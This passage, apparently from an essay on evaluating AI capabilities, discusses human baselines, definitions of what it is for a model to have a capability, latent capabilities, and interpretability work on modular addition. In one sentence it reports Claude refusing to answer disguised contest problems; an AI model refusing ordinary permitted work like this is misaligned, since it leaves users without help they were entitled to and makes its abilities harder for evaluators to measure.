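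Real measurements, like the invented case of Fred and George, show how much people's performance depends on preparation. METR's contractors took far longer than maintainers on the same few problems. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people did better than language models on the grammar of sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen later gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

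The choice of test can favour people as well. The games in ARC-AGI-3 rely on basic ideas about objects and simple physics because people have them. If the same games appeared as long lists of numbers, people would probably lose much of their advantage.

This is a good argument against treating people as an example of unlimited competence, but a much weaker one against comparing them with machines, because the comparison measures how much performance each loses from a particular change. If a model loses far more than people do, the difference needs explaining, even if people would fail at many other things. People's abilities also extend well beyond the conditions that shaped them. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for programming, and schools don't teach most of what people do at work.

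Human performance is therefore a useful reference point but not the top of the scale, and a machine may cope with changes that people can't. Meertens and colleagues object to "human-level" as a goal partly because it implies that ability has a single dimension. They prefer to describe each system by a profile of several abilities, assessed in the domain where it operates. They draw a comparison with a highly social bird and a mostly solitary octopus, which need different information to survive but may be equally responsive to what each needs.

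### What it means to have a capability

All four arguments concern what a test can show, and a clearer definition of capability might help to answer them. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), propose roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This separates inability from not trying, so Claude's refusals to answer disguised contest problems don't show that it couldn't have solved them.

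A model may also need enough computation for a proper attempt. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. In one question, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model has to identify what. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only a few repetitions would have underestimated the model.

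Definitions of this form have a known difficulty. Barack and Jaegle discuss a wire that seems able to conduct electricity but goes dead whenever someone tests it with a battery, perhaps because of a deliberate short circuit. A model with a filter that blocks every dangerous answer is similar. Whether it has the capability depends on whether we mean the model alone or the model and filter together.

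Harding and Sharadin's definition also doesn't exclude Block's machine, which would reliably succeed at conversation. Other recent definitions are fairly undemanding too. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) says a model has a capability if its average performance stays well above a baseline over a range of questions and prompts, and persists under minor changes in meaning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, so one failure doesn't establish a weakness. The version of Olmo 3 trained on duplicates of murder mysteries would probably satisfy both definitions for mysteries of that type, even though it didn't improve on other detective puzzles. Evaluators can use these definitions to establish that a capability exists, but they still have to find out how widely it applies.

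*The Master Key Hypothesis* also separates latent capabilities, which prompting the model or directly adjusting its internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. The original maths model in Wang and Heckel's experiment falls between the two, because it needed training, but hardly any instruction, to catch up with its fine-tuned versions.

### Looking inside the model

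Researchers can also examine how a model produces its answers. Block's conclusion doesn't require a machine to think as people do. He imagines Martians who behave like us but have very different psychological mechanisms, and calls it chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. Only some mechanisms, such as looking up every reply, count against a system. Millière and Rathkopf take a similar view of language models, though they think human abilities are a sensible place to start.

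Their main example of internal evidence is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round, so that 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In 2022 Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that learned to do such sums. At one stage of training it had developed a general method but still had memorised answers, which interfered with the method and lowered its score on new sums. The score recovered after later training removed the memorised answers. An evaluator who saw only the earlier score could have concluded that the network had done little more than memorise. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues found that even a fully trained network can contain several methods for the same task, which may interfere with one another.

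These studies were possible because the networks were small and the task was simple enough for researchers to recognise a correct method. Leading models are far larger and handle many more kinds of task. Even if researchers found a general method in one of them, the model might use it only for questions in a certain form. Internal evidence is therefore most useful alongside altered versions of the tests. Once researchers know what a method relies on, they can predict which alteration should break it and test that prediction.

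### A distinction of degree

Systems can't be strictly divided into the competent and the merely fitted. The network that learned modular addition had both a general method and a store of memorised answers, so neither label describes it. Barack and Jaegle's argument also rules out competence without a stated range, and the argument from broad training rules out defining competence by its origin. Human ability, the one apparent example of ability without limits, is specialised too.

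Block's argument shows that behaviour can't logically guarantee the right kind of inner process. It matters much less for practical testing, because no real system can store an answer to everything an unpredictable tester might ask.

There is still a difference between an agent that finds the coin wherever it is and one that runs to the right, and a tester can detect it by moving the coin. Agents vary by degree in how many kinds of change they can cope with, how large those changes can be, and how much new experience they need before they succeed again.
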